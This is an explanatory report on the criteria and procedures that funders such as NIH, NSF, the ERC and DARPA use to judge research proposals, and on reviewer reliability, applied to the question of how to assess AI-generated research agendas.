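# Judging AI-generated research agendas by the criteria of funding agencies

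## What do funding agencies mean by novelty and feasibility?

Funding agencies decide whether to pay for research before anyone can know what it will find. They ask outside experts to judge applicants' plans, and give them written criteria so that every plan is judged on the same points. The wording differs between agencies, but novelty and feasibility recur. Novelty is how far a proposal departs from existing work. Feasibility is how likely the researchers are to complete the work as planned, with the methods and resources they have stated.

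An AI system can write a hundred research plans in an hour, but their worth stays unknown until someone carries them out, which can take years. Funders have long faced the same problem with human plans, and its scale is growing. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of medical research, had more than 35,000 applications under review for its January 2027 funding round, according to its *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices*. That already exceeded the previous record of 33,640, from May 2026, and more applications were still to come. Nobody can test that many plans by doing the research, so reviewers judge the written plans.

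A research idea is a question with a suggested way of answering it, usually written in a page or less. For example, someone might suspect that gut bacteria explain why an antidepressant helps some patients and not others, and suggest comparing stool samples from the two groups. A proposal develops the idea into aims, methods and a plan that a funder could accept or refuse. Here it might specify 400 patients from three hospitals, a sequencing method, a statistical analysis, a timetable and a budget. A research agenda is a set of related projects in order of priority, meant to guide work over months or years. In this example, the agenda might begin with the comparison, transplant the bacteria into mice only if the comparison finds a difference, and leave a clinical trial for last. Direction-setting is choosing which questions to pursue before any results are known, such as deciding to study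 bacteria when genes or dosage might explain the difference just as well.

### NIH's three factors

NIH reviewers gave most research applications due before January 25, 2025 a separate score on each of five criteria: significance, innovation, approach, investigators and environment (the institution where the work will happen). For applications due on or after that date, reviewers follow NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework*, under which they still consider all five criteria, but in three groups. NIH (2023) said it made the change because researchers had complained that the process was too complicated, with reviewers spending their effort on policy compliance, and that an applicant's reputation, good or bad, influenced the results too much.

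Factor 1, Importance of the Research, combines significance and innovation under the question "Should it be done?" Reviewers assume that the project succeeds, then consider what the field would learn and how valuable that would be. NIH tells them to judge the importance of the project, not the disease, so a minor study of cancer earns no credit for the importance of cancer. Factor 2, Rigor and Feasibility, covers the approach under the question "Can it be done well?" Reviewers give no numerical score for Factor 3, Expertise and Resources. They either mark the team and institution as appropriate for the project or identify and describe a gap.

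Reviewers score Factor 1, Factor 2 and the application's overall impact from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), with 5 as average. Overall impact is the reviewer's estimate of how likely the project is to have a "sustained, powerful influence" on its field. NIH tells reviewers not to calculate it by averaging the two factor scores. The overall score can't be better than the Factor 1 score, but the other two factors can make it worse.

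If a proposal scores 4 for importance and 1 for rigor and feasibility, the average is 2.5, but under NIH's rule the overall score should be no better than 4. If the two scores are swapped, the average is still 2.5, but the reviewer may give any overall score from 1 upward, depending on how much the weaknesses in the plan matter. NIH reasons that a sound method cannot make an unimportant project more influential. NIH's *Reviewer Guide*, a sheet for panel meetings from January 2026, describes Factor 1 as "the primary driver of overall impact." Staff and advisory councils decide separately which applications to fund. NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026) invited comments on how the agency reports the results of review.

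Innovation no longer has its own score. Reviewers consider it within Factor 1, and only insofar as it affects the importance of the work. Some projects are important because they develop a new method, while others use an established method to answer a critical question. For the second kind, NIH tells reviewers that the absence of innovation "does not detract" from the importance of the research, and its reviewer training adds that they need not comment on innovation at all (NIH, 2025). An AI-written plan with almost nothing new in it can therefore earn a 1 on the NIH scale. A good Factor 1 score also doesn't show how novel the reviewers thought the plan was, because it combines novelty with importance.

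NIH treats feasibility as something to weigh, too. Rigor concerns whether the study will produce unbiased and reproducible data, which depends on factors such as controls, sample size and the analysis plan. Feasibility concerns whether the approach is sound and achievable in the time proposed, including what the researchers will do when something goes wrong. NIH tells reviewers not to expect a detailed answer to every possible obstacle and not to be risk averse. Where success is uncertain, they should ask whether the potential for a major advance makes up for the uncertainty. NIH doesn't specify how large the potential advance must be to justify a given risk, so one reviewer may accept a one-in-three chance of success for a large enough payoff while another may not, and both will have followed the guidance.

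### The National Science Foundation, the European Research Council and DARPA

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most fields of science outside medicine, judges proposals by two criteria. *Chapter III*, the review chapter of NSF's proposal guide, defines Intellectual Merit as the potential to advance knowledge and Broader Impacts as the potential to benefit society. Reviewers consider the same five elements for both criteria. For novelty, they consider how far the work explores "creative, original, or potentially transformative concepts." For feasibility, which the elements do not name, they consider whether the plan is well reasoned and includes a way to assess success, whether the people are qualified, and whether they have adequate resources.

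The National Science Board, which sets NSF's policy, later added the word "transformative" to increase support for transformative proposals, as NSF explained at the time. The word sets a higher bar than "original," since a study can be the first of its kind without transforming anything. NSF reviewers rate each proposal from Excellent to Poor, with no rule like NIH's that ties the overall rating to one criterion. The proposal guide in force in November 2026 dates from 2024, and NSF expects its replacement to take effect in early 2027.

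For a 2025 report on merit review at NSF, the Board surveyed the agency's staff about the two criteria. Some 96% found it clear how to assess Intellectual Merit, but only 53% found it clear how to assess Broader Impacts. While 61% said they gave more weight to Intellectual Merit, 34% weighed the two equally and 5% gave more weight to Broader Impacts. The Board recommended keeping both criteria, refining their definitions and renaming Broader Impacts "Societal Benefits." These answers come from staff, not from the outside experts who write most reviews. Still, if nearly half of the people who run the process are unsure how to judge social benefit, scores for it will be weak evidence of a plan's quality, whether a person or an AI wrote the plan.

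The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of investigator-led basic research, has a single criterion, scientific excellence, which panels apply to both the project and its lead researcher. They consider how ground-breaking and ambitious the project's aims are, and whether the approach is feasible given that ambition. Novelty therefore counts more directly than at NIH. A careful study that applies a standard method to an urgent medical question could get the best possible score from NIH reviewers but would probably do poorly at the ERC.

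Program managers at DARPA, the US military's agency for advanced research, select and oversee sets of projects. For each program they want to start, they have to answer a list of questions that George Heilmeier drew up as the agency's director in the 1970s. What are you trying to do, without jargon? How do people do it today, and what are the limits of that? What is new in your approach, and why do you think it will succeed? Who cares? What are the risks, how much will it cost, and how long will it take? What midterm and final "exams" will show whether it is working?

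Heilmeier judges novelty against current practice, so an unfamiliar idea alone is not enough. His question about exams, which has no close equivalent at NIH, lets others check later whether the plan was feasible. In the antidepressant study, a midterm exam might be to recruit 150 patients in the first year. If the researchers recruit only 40, it will be clear that the plan was too optimistic.

### What reviewers look for in practice

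Reviewers may apply criteria other than the official ones. In *Criteria for assessing grant applications*, Hug and Aeschbach (2020) gathered 12 studies that identified reviewers' criteria from interviews, surveys, or the reviews themselves. They extracted 312 criteria, sorted them into 15 types, and recorded what each criterion applied to, such as the research question, the budget or the applicant.

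Originality was the only criterion that appeared in all 12 studies. Feasibility, relevance to science and relevance to the wider world each appeared in eight. Otherwise, the studies overlapped little. Eight of the 12 covered medicine and health, and all the data came from the United States and continental Europe, so these findings may not apply to physics or to funders in Asia.

Reviewers applied originality and relevance only to the project itself, mostly to its question, topic and expected results. They judged feasibility from the project plan, budget and facilities, but also from the applicant's qualifications, past performance and reputation. A strong record gives reviewers a quick way to judge whether someone can do the work. This matters for AI-written plans because, without a named applicant, reviewers have to judge this ability from the text of the proposal.

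Hug and Aeschbach note that this makes grant review biased if, as is commonly held, reviewers should judge ideas and not people. They do not recommend removing the applicant from the assessment, because they think the social and scientific sides of review are inseparable. NIH has since moved partway toward removing the applicant. Its reviewers may still recognize a famous name, but they are not allowed to praise the investigators in their comments and cannot give them a numerical score.

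Reviewers also judge the writing. Clarity and completeness together made up 23% of all the criteria that Hug and Aeschbach coded, against 10% each for originality and feasibility, and the gap is wider if repeated mentions within a study count only once. These figures show how often a criterion appears in the studies' lists, not how much it affects a score. They still suggest a problem for judging AI-written plans. A clear and complete proposal from a human applicant is some evidence of careful thought, but language models produce clear, complete-looking text so easily that the same polish is much weaker evidence about the underlying idea.

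### New to whom?

A reviewer who calls a proposal novel may mean that it is new to the reviewer, which depends on what the reviewer has read. A psychiatrist might find the gut-bacteria study startling, while a microbiologist on the same panel has seen five like it. Or the reviewer may mean that it is new to the field because nobody has published such a study. This is a firmer claim, since anyone can search the literature. But others may have tried the study, failed and published nothing, or they may have decided that it was not worth doing.

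Finally, a proposal may be new only in how it combines familiar parts. NIH explicitly counts novel uses of existing concepts, methods or technologies as innovation.

All three senses apply to an AI-generated plan, but some are easier to meet than others. A language model has trained on far more text than any reviewer has read, so it can easily offer something that is new to the reviewer but that someone else published years ago. New combinations are even easier to produce. A list of 1,000 known concepts contains 499,500 possible pairs, and a program could print them all in a second, though most would be worthless. This is a good argument for NIH's approach of crediting novelty only where it adds to the importance of the work. Newness to the field is harder to fake, and reviewers can check it the same way for human and AI plans, by searching for earlier work, preferably with the help of a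 specialist who knows which failed attempts were never published.

Funders sometimes also use "original" to mean that the idea is the applicant's own. In July 2025 NIH announced that it would not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicants' original ideas, and would not consider them. A plan that an AI system wrote alone fails this test by definition. The test determines whether a plan is eligible but doesn't assess its quality, so researchers outside the agency can still judge such a plan by NIH's other criteria.

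### Feasible for whom?

Feasibility also has several senses, and a plan can be feasible in one sense but not in another. The table uses the antidepressant study as its example.

| Feasible in | What could go wrong | Where NIH reviewers consider it | Does it apply with no human author? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | The bacteria vary so much between people that 400 patients are too few to show a difference | Factor 2 | Yes, in full |
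| Time | The hospitals need five years to recruit the patients, and the plan allows three | Factor 2 | Yes, if the plan names a setting and a timetable |
| Team | Nobody in the group has handled oxygen-sensitive bacteria | Factor 3, with no number | Only once someone takes the plan on |
| Money | Sequencing costs twice the sum requested | Separately, with no effect on the score | Only if the plan includes a budget |

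NIH's review criteria separate the research plan from the team that would carry it out, which makes them usable for AI-written proposals even though they weren't designed for that purpose. Under Factor 2, NIH tells reviewers to assume that the expertise and resources are present when they judge the research plan. For example, a comment that too few people have the disease to fill the study belongs under Factor 2, while a comment that this team has never recruited such patients belongs under Factor 3. Reviewers could therefore score an AI-written proposal on Factors 1 and 2 as they would a human one, and leave Factor 3 blank until a laboratory adopts the proposal.

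Human applicants usually propose work that their own laboratory can do, because they will have to do it. An AI system has no such limit, and may write a plan that needs a patient registry, an instrument and a specialist that no single institution has. A reviewer who assumes the resources are present would miss this problem. One remedy is to make the system write for a laboratory with a stated staff and budget, so that reviewers can judge all four kinds of feasibility.

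The other funders' criteria apply less evenly to AI-generated agendas. The European Research Council's panels judge the lead researcher as well as the project, so half of their assessment can't be applied when there is no researcher. NSF reviewers would have to drop the element on qualifications, and could judge the one on resources only if an institution were named. Heilmeier's questions apply almost unchanged, since none of them concerns the applicant's record.

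Heilmeier's questions also come closest to fitting a research agenda. Reviewers at NIH, NSF and the European Research Council mostly judge proposals one at a time, and their criteria do not cover whether the mouse experiments should wait for the patient comparison, or whether the whole line of work should take priority over a rival one. A DARPA manager who answers Heilmeier's questions for a program of several projects has to explain what the projects would achieve together and which results would justify continuing.

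## How do panels and program managers decide what to fund?

Criteria tell reviewers what to look for, but an agency still has to turn several experts' opinions into one decision, and it nearly always has more good plans than it can fund. At NIH and NSF, researchers propose their own ideas, outside experts rate them, and agency staff choose mostly from the top of the ranking. At DARPA, a program manager picks a goal first and then looks for projects that could reach it. Since late 2025, NIH and NSF have moved closer to DARPA's approach by shifting some of the choice from panels to staff.

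### One application's path through NIH

Suppose a psychiatrist asks NIH to pay for the antidepressant study, which would compare the gut bacteria of 400 patients. NIH sends the application to a panel, called a study section, and at least three members write critiques. Each of these members gives the study factor scores and a preliminary overall impact score, where 1 is the best.

Those preliminary scores determine which applications the panel will discuss. NIH normally takes only the better-scoring half to the meeting, a step reviewers call triage. If the psychiatrist's three reviewers give a 2, a 3 and a 4, the average of 3.0 will probably be good enough for discussion. Applicants whose proposals are not discussed receive the critiques but no overall score.

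At the meeting, the three assigned reviewers may change their minds as the other members question them. Then the whole panel votes, including the members who wrote no critique. *Scoring & Summary Statements*, a guide for applicants from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, describes the procedure. The assigned reviewers enter their final scores where the rest of the panel can see them, and each member then privately marks a whole number. NIH averages the votes, rounds to one decimal place and multiplies by ten. Suppose a panel has 20 members, 17 of whom wrote no critique. If six members vote 2, ten vote 3 and four vote 4, the average is 2.9 and the application gets a 29.

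Some panels score more generously than others, so NIH also converts many scores into percentiles. *Scoring and Summary Statements*, from NIH's neurological institute (NINDS), describes the percentile as a ranking against the applications that the same panel reviewed at its last three meetings. If 36 of the last 240 applications scored better than 29, the study lands at about the 15th percentile. This corrects for a harsh or lenient panel but not for a strong or weak field, since half the applications to a panel fall in the bottom half even if all of them are excellent.

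The institute that would fund the grant then conducts a second review. Its advisory council, made up of scientists and members of the public, considers the scores, the written record of the first review, the views of program staff and the institute's priorities, according to the University of Arizona's guidance for applicants. Program staff draw up a funding plan, and the institute's director makes the final decision (NIH, 2026). NIH's *Why Does It Take Time After Advisory Council* (2026) explains that after the council meets, the institute still has to work out how much money is left after funding its existing grants and check for problems such as financial conflicts of interest.

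The panel only advises, but for years NIH usually followed its advice. About half of NIH's institutes set a payline, a cut-off score or percentile, and normally funded applications that beat it. Staff at some institutes could move an application up or down the list. Richard Nakamura, a former head of NIH's review center, said such exceptions made up fewer than 5% of grants, according to Good Morning America.

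### NIH gives its staff more room

In November 2025 NIH announced a Unified Funding Strategy, which took effect with the January 2026 council round. Institutes may no longer rely on paylines. NIH told them to consider peer review "in its entirety," along with health priorities, the mix of topics, applicants' career stage, the geographic spread of grants and the money available. Institute directors still decide what to fund. NIH leaders argued that paylines based funding decisions on a single number, which might reflect one or two aspects of an application more than the rest.

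Without a payline, outsiders need another way to see why one application was funded and another was not. NIH's *Leveraging Funding Policies Framework* asks institutes to consider how to document and communicate their decisions, which is a weak requirement now that those decisions depend more on judgment.

After a federal shutdown in the fall of 2025 canceled many review meetings, NIH cut the share of applications that most panels discuss so that it could catch up. It extended the arrangement in April 2026 and again in September, because the number of applications had reached a record. Panels now vote the middle third "competitive but not discussed," and institutes can fund those applications too. An applicant can therefore win a grant based on three written critiques that the full panel never debated.

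In August 2026, NIH proposed to withhold the overall impact score. Panels would vote as before, and NIH would still calculate the average, but only to sort applications into three categories. Applicants, program staff, institute directors and advisory councils would not see the score or percentile.

| | Usual practice | Practice through the January 2027 round | August 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
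| Share the panel discusses | About 50% | 30–35% | About 50% |
| Overall result for discussed applications | Score, often with a percentile | Score, often with a percentile | "Most competitive" (top 25%) or "competitive" (26–50%) |
| Result for the rest | "Not discussed" | "Competitive but not discussed" or "not competitive and not discussed" | "Not discussed" |
| Record of the discussion | Narrative summary | One sentence on how far members agreed, plus bullet points | Narrative summary |

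NIH's main reason for proposing to report categories instead of numerical scores is that scores are imprecise. Its working group of agency leaders described them as estimates with "imperfect discriminative ability," so an application scored 27 may be no better than one scored 29. NIH also argued that staff would pay more attention to the critiques and the panel's discussion if they had no number to rely on. It added that NSF, the Department of Energy and the Department of Agriculture already report results without one. *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes* (2026) explains that the categories are deliberately wide because narrower ones might turn into new paylines.

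Many scientific societies objected. The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) pointed out that the overall score is the only result of review that includes every panel member's vote. The written critiques and factor scores, which NIH would still release, come from the three assigned reviewers. AIBS (2026) asked NIH to keep giving the score to at least staff and councils, and to test any change before applying it everywhere.

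The Society for Neuroscience (SfN, 2026) conceded that a score may not distinguish two applications that rank close together, but it can still distinguish one near the top of a category from one near the bottom. SfN warned that under NIH's plan, peer review would become an eligibility screen and administrators would make the real choice. It also criticized NIH for not disclosing the studies or data behind the plan, and found the plan hard to reconcile with NIH's own instruction to consider peer review in its entirety.

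NIH's funding rate, roughly 13% of applications in fiscal year 2025, supports the worry about screening. Out of 100 applications, 25 would be "most competitive" and about 13 would be funded. Even if every grant went to the top category, staff would be choosing about half of that category without knowing which applications the panel preferred.

Marcum (2026), in *My Response to Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes from NIH Peer Review*, predicted that program officers would piece together undocumented "shadow rankings" from the critiques. That seems likely, since officers could still add up the factor scores, but the total would be cruder than the number NIH had hidden. Marcum also objected that "Competitive" would cover both applications that just missed and those that need a complete redesign. Researchers need to know which kind they have when deciding whether to resubmit.

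Critics also suggested ways to handle imprecise scores without hiding them. The Open Research Funders Group proposed reporting each score's uncertainty and trying lotteries for some awards. These proposals address NIH's stated concern more directly than the three categories do. If a 27 and a 29 are indistinguishable, staff could see that from a published margin of error, and could still see that a 20 and a 45 are different. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, wanted NIH to report the categories next to the scores, and to publish an analysis of the practical effects first. NIH stopped taking comments on October 13, 2026, and had announced no decision by early December.

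At least one reviewer thinks panel scores now hardly affect what NIH funds. DrugMonkey (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, sat on a panel that scored applications for fiscal year 2026 and later looked up which ones NIH had funded. Few had been, and some of those were not, as the blogger remembered it, among the best scored. In the post, *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, the blogger also noted that NIH used to fund nearly everything down to about the 9th percentile and now does so only to the 4th. One panel member's memory is weak evidence, and NIH was making fewer awards anyway because it had begun paying several years of a grant at once. Still, the blogger raises the possibility that if the vote no longer decides much, reviewers will start writing critiques to persuade staff, which would make the critiques weaker evidence about the science.

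### More applications, and less review for each

Funders are also short of time. The Research on Research Institute, which studies how funders work, collected figures from 12 of them, including the European Research Council and the medical charity Wellcome. Applications rose by an average of 57% between 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 2025. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports a 142% rise for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The applications also looked better, with only 5% falling below the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018.

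Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led the analysis, say that nobody can yet determine how much of this AI caused. Lack of money is another reason, because rejected applicants try again when success rates fall. DrugMonkey attributes part of NIH's crowding to well-scored applications that went unfunded in 2025 and were resubmitted. Whatever the cause, Rees and Wilsdon's main worry is that if nearly every application clears the bar, panels will have to choose among them more or less arbitrarily. They want funders to give more weight to researchers and their track records and less to written proposals. That may work for people, but an AI system has no track record to judge.

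Since September 25, 2025, NIH has accepted no more than six applications a year from any one investigator, according to WashU's *NIH Funding Policy Updates and Considerations*. This cap has not stopped the growth in applications, since both record rounds came after it took effect. Few researchers ever wrote more than six a year, and the cap does not prevent thousands of people from each sending one more than they used to.

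NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a December memo to staff, lowered the minimum number of reviews per proposal from three to two. NSF had lost 43 days to the shutdown and many of its staff to job cuts, and it had to commit its 2026 budget by the end of September 2026. If a program officer can't get two outside reviews, an NSF employee with the right expertise, including the program officer handling the proposal, may write one of them. NSF described this as a rare exception and promised that outside review would remain a "hallmark" of its process.

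The memo also made panel discussion optional. NSF program officers could already turn down a proposal with poor reviews before the panel met. They can now also recommend a proposal for funding before the panel meets, and panelists can no longer ask to discuss proposals that staff have set aside. When a panel does meet, its summary should usually be at most five sentences. A program officer with two reviews, one of them from a colleague, thus has far more say than one who had to answer to three outside reviewers and a panel.

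In Britain, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder, wants to halve the time it takes to process applications by 2031. Its target for projects that researchers propose themselves is 90 days, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026). In September 2026 UKRI announced eight measures and began introducing them the following month. Staff will test rejecting weak applications before outside experts see them. In suitable calls with many applications, applicants will review one another's proposals, a system called distributed peer review. Applicants for higher-risk awards may have to attend an interview, partly so that UKRI can be sure who is behind the application. UKRI will also run AI tools on past applications and compare the results with the decisions it made.

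Wider use of limits on how many applications a university can submit may affect researchers more than any other measure. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, gives the example of a doctoral training call in which each institution could lead only one bid. Such limits save UKRI work by making universities do the sorting, but an evaluation UKRI commissioned warned that universities may be less practiced at it. The decisive choice among research ideas can then happen inside a university, before any funder's criteria apply.

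### How a program manager builds a program

DARPA sets a goal before it asks for proposals. It employs about 100 program managers, mostly scientists and engineers who come from universities, companies or other agencies and leave after three to five years. A manager begins with something the military would want but nobody can yet do, and has to persuade DARPA's leadership to pursue it by answering Heilmeier's questions. If they approve, the manager publishes a call that describes the goal. Government experts evaluate the proposals, but the manager recommends which to fund, and can choose a set of projects that take different approaches to the same goal.

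ARPA-E, which Congress created in 2007, applies this model to energy technology. Its managers, called program directors, write targets into their calls for proposals. In 2010, one program asked for ways to store electricity on the grid that could eventually cost less than $100 per kilowatt-hour. Its projects included flow batteries, flywheels and compressed air. They did not all need to work. If the batteries proved too expensive, the flywheels might still meet the target, but a second battery project with the same weakness would have added little.

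Once the projects start, the program manager sets milestones with each team, visits them, and checks their progress against the milestones. The manager can also change the plan or stop the funding. An NIH grant, by contrast, usually runs its full term unless something goes badly wrong.

Being able to stop projects early changes which ones are worth starting. Suppose that four risky projects cost $4 million each, $1 million of it in the first year. Funding all four to completion costs $16 million. If a test after the first year shows that three have failed, and the manager stops them, the total is $7 million: $4 million for the first year and $3 million to finish the remaining project. A manager who can do this can afford to fund risky projects that a panel would reasonably refuse, provided that the test is good. A milestone that a slow but sound project misses will end that project along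 with the failed ones.

### Do managers choose better than the scores?

In *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney use ARPA-E's internal selection records to compare the proposals program directors chose with those that ranked highest by average review score. They report that program directors favored proposals on which the reviewers disagreed, especially when at least one reviewer thought highly of the proposal. For example, if three reviewers scored one proposal 4, 4 and 4 out of five and another 5, 5 and 2, both would average 4 and rank equally, but the second would have had a better chance at ARPA-E.

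Funding proposals that reviewers disagree about is sensible, because one enthusiastic expert may have seen something the others missed. A manager who can read all the reviews, put the objections to the applicants and stop the project later also risks less by being wrong. Goldstein and Kearney conclude that the practice leads ARPA-E to fund more uncertain and more creative ideas. But disagreement isn't itself a sign of quality, since the reviewer who gave the low score is sometimes the only one who noticed an error.

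Their second study, *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020), followed ARPA-E projects after the award. Managers changed budgets, timetables and milestones, and projects that fell behind were more likely to end early. So managers had some control over the losses from the risks they accepted at selection.

From 1990 to 2006, NSF program officers could make small grants for exploratory research without outside review, on the theory that panels avoid risky work. Wagner and Alexander (2013), in *Evaluating transformative research programmes*, examined roughly 5,000 of these grants through citations, interviews and a survey, and judged that the program had produced transformative results. Some of that evidence is grant holders' opinions of their own work, so it deserves less weight. Surprisingly, program officers spent less than 1% of their budgets this way, though they were allowed to spend up to 5%. Giving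 staff discretion doesn't guarantee that they will take risks, particularly if a failed grant is easier to blame on one officer than on a panel.

By contrast, Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative discretion in scientific funding*, found that reviewers' scores predicted who would go on to an independent research career better than staff's funding choices did. They studied a competitive NIH fellowship for researchers who had recently finished their doctorates, in which staff sometimes passed over applicants with better scores and funded others with worse ones.

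These findings conflict less than they seem to. The fellowship staff were picking promising people one at a time, with no goal for the group as a whole and no milestones to check. ARPA-E's directors had designed the program themselves, knew what each project would add to it, and could end projects that failed. NIH's new strategy gives its staff more of the freedom that ARPA-E directors have, but without most of the other conditions they work under. The fellowship study gives reason for concern about this, although it covered only early-career fellowships and can't show how well NIH staff will choose among large research projects.

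### One proposal or a whole program

If NIH received three strong applications on gut bacteria and antidepressants, each proposing to compare stool samples from two groups of patients, the panel would score each on its merits, and all three might do very well. The scoring doesn't require anyone to notice that the second and third studies would add little once the first had reported its results. If anyone did notice, it would be the institute's staff, who weigh the balance of topics. The National Science Board wants NSF to give more weight to this kind of balance and has recommended that the agency build its portfolio of awards centrally (NSF, 2025).

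A program manager with the same budget would probably fund one comparison of patients, put some money into testing whether genes or dosage explain the difference instead, and delay the mouse experiments until the first results came in. Such a plan is close to a research agenda, whereas a panel ranks separate proposals that other people thought of. Giving an AI system the manager's job would therefore be a better test of whether it can set research directions than sending its proposals one by one to a panel.

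## How much do reviewers disagree about the same proposal?

NIH wants to stop reporting overall scores partly because it considers them imprecise. A score is imprecise if different reviewers would probably have scored the same proposal differently. Researchers measure this by having several people score the same proposals separately, and they usually find a lot of disagreement. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) puts the typical reliability of reviews of grant proposals and journal articles between 0.10 and 0.40, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

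### How to measure agreement

Suppose that 12 reviewers share four proposals, so that three different people score each one. They use NIH's scale, so low scores are good.

| Proposal | First score | Second score | Third score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 |

The scores vary partly because some proposals are better than others, so A averages 2 and D averages 6. They also vary because people disagree about the same proposal: one reviewer gave B a 7 and another gave it a 2. Inter-rater reliability is the share of the variation that comes from the proposals and not from who reviewed them. Researchers usually calculate it as an intraclass correlation (ICC), which Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, define in this way:

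ICC = variance between proposals / (variance between proposals + variance between reviewers)

The variance between reviewers measures the spread of the scores that a single proposal receives. The variance between proposals measures the spread in their merit, meaning only the average score each would get from an unlimited number of such reviewers. If all reviewers share a prejudice, its effect on the scores counts as merit, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) can't detect it.

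In the table, the scores for the four proposals have variances of 3, 7, 4 and 4, which average 4.5. The four proposals' average scores have a variance of 2.67, but some of that is chance, because averages of three reviewers would differ even if the proposals were equally good. Chance accounts for 4.5 / 3, or 1.5, which leaves 1.17 for differences between the proposals. The ICC is therefore 1.17 / (1.17 + 4.5), or about 0.21, meaning that only about a fifth of the variation in these scores comes from the proposals.

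### Results since 1981

In the best-known early experiment, published in 1981, Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon sent 150 proposals that NSF had already reviewed to a new set of reviewers. Whether a proposal deserved a grant often depended on which reviewers judged it, which they blamed on the "luck of the reviewer draw." Cicchetti (1991) later calculated the reliability of a single NSF review as 0.18 in chemical dynamics and 0.37 in economics.

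The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), collected 134,991 reviews written for four Norwegian funders from 2013 to 2024 and could use 89,284 of them. The table compares its results with earlier ones compiled in *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) and with that paper's own estimate for NIH. Reviewers gave all the scores before any panel discussion.

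| Funder | Proposals | Reliability of one review | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 150 | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68, with about four reviewers |
| Australian Research Council, without the weakest 22% | 2,331 | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46, with about four |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | 0.26 | 0.50, with about three |
| NIH, 2014–2016 | 2,076 | 0.34 | 0.6, with about three |
| Four Norwegian funders | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.50–0.65, with three to five |

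The figures are similar across four decades, several countries and many fields. Hesselberg and colleagues found that most disagreement came from how a particular reviewer reacted to a particular proposal, which a funder can't predict or correct. They calculated that correcting every score for how harsh or lenient its reviewer usually is would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. They therefore doubt that training reviewers would help much.

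### How many reviewers would be enough?

Averaging several reviews cancels some of the disagreement, since one reviewer's doubts tend to offset another's enthusiasm. If r is the reliability of one review and k is the number of reviewers, the Spearman–Brown formula gives R, the reliability of their average:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.2 and there are three reviewers, R is 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43. The last column of the table is the square root of R, which limits how closely another judge can match the reviewers' average.

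| Reviewers (k) | Reliability of their average (R) | Highest correlation another judge can expect (√R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Each added reviewer raises R by less than the one before. Going from one reviewer to four raises R by 0.3, and the next 0.3 takes 12 more reviewers. Statisticians often treat 0.75 as the threshold for good reliability, and Hesselberg and colleagues estimated that the Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14 reviewers per application to reach it. An NIH advisory group once recommended at least four. In *Sample Size and Precision in NIH Peer Review*, Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan (2008) calculated that NIH would need substantially more to get the precision it asked for. Assigning 12 reviewers to each of 35,000 applications in a single funding round would require 420,000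 reviews.

The last column shows a limit because a panel's average is part merit and part noise, and a judge who works separately can't predict the noise. Even scores that matched every proposal's merit exactly would correlate with the panel's average at only √R. (The covariance of merit with the average equals the variance in merit, so dividing by the two standard deviations leaves the square root of merit's share of the average's variance.) For three reviewers, the limit is √0.43, or 0.65. A second panel of three has its own noise, so its average would correlate with the first panel's at only 0.43.

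Disagreement among reviewers changes what counts as a good result when someone compares an AI system's scores with those of human reviewers. Three more experts would do no better than a system whose scores correlate at 0.43 with the average of three reviewers, even though that correlation looks mediocre. A correlation of 0.8 would be suspicious, because it might be a fluke in a small sample or the system might have had access to the reviews. Before judging the result, one needs to know how well the reviewers agree with each other on those same proposals.

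### What disagreement does to funding decisions

Bartoš and Martinková convert reliability into the share of grants that go to the wrong proposals. In the NIH sample, where r was 0.34 and the success rate about 18%, they estimate that 40% of the applications chosen by score are not among the best 18%. Choosing at random would get 82% wrong. Many of the mistakes in review are small because the applications were close to the cutoff. The calculation assumes that noise is the only fault in reviewers' scores, so the true error rate is higher if reviewers consistently undervalue some kinds of work.

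The error rate depends strongly on the share of proposals a funder can fund. Bartoš and Martinková estimate that it was as low as 18% for NSF proposals, about half of which succeeded, and as high as 75% for a set of applications reviewed by AIBS, where 5% succeeded and each had two reviewers. NIH's success rate has since fallen to roughly 13%, so its error rate has probably risen even if its reviewers judge as well as before.

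Graves and colleagues (2011) took the scores that Australian panels had given 2,705 applications and simulated redrawing the reviewers at random many times. As Wang (2026) summarizes in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, 59% of the 620 funded applications would sometimes have been rejected with different reviewers. Only about 250, or 9% of all the applications, were funded every time. Those 250 were probably strong, but the other 370 funded applications were partly lucky, and some of the rejected ones were as good as these.

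### Does discussion help?

Panels meet so that members can correct one another's mistakes, and members' scores are usually much closer after a meeting. To find out whether the scores are also more reliable, researchers have to give the same proposals to more than one panel. Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) divided 30 reviewers at random into two panels and had both score the same 65 Academy of Finland applications. The two panels' scores after discussion agreed no better than the averages of their members' scores before it.

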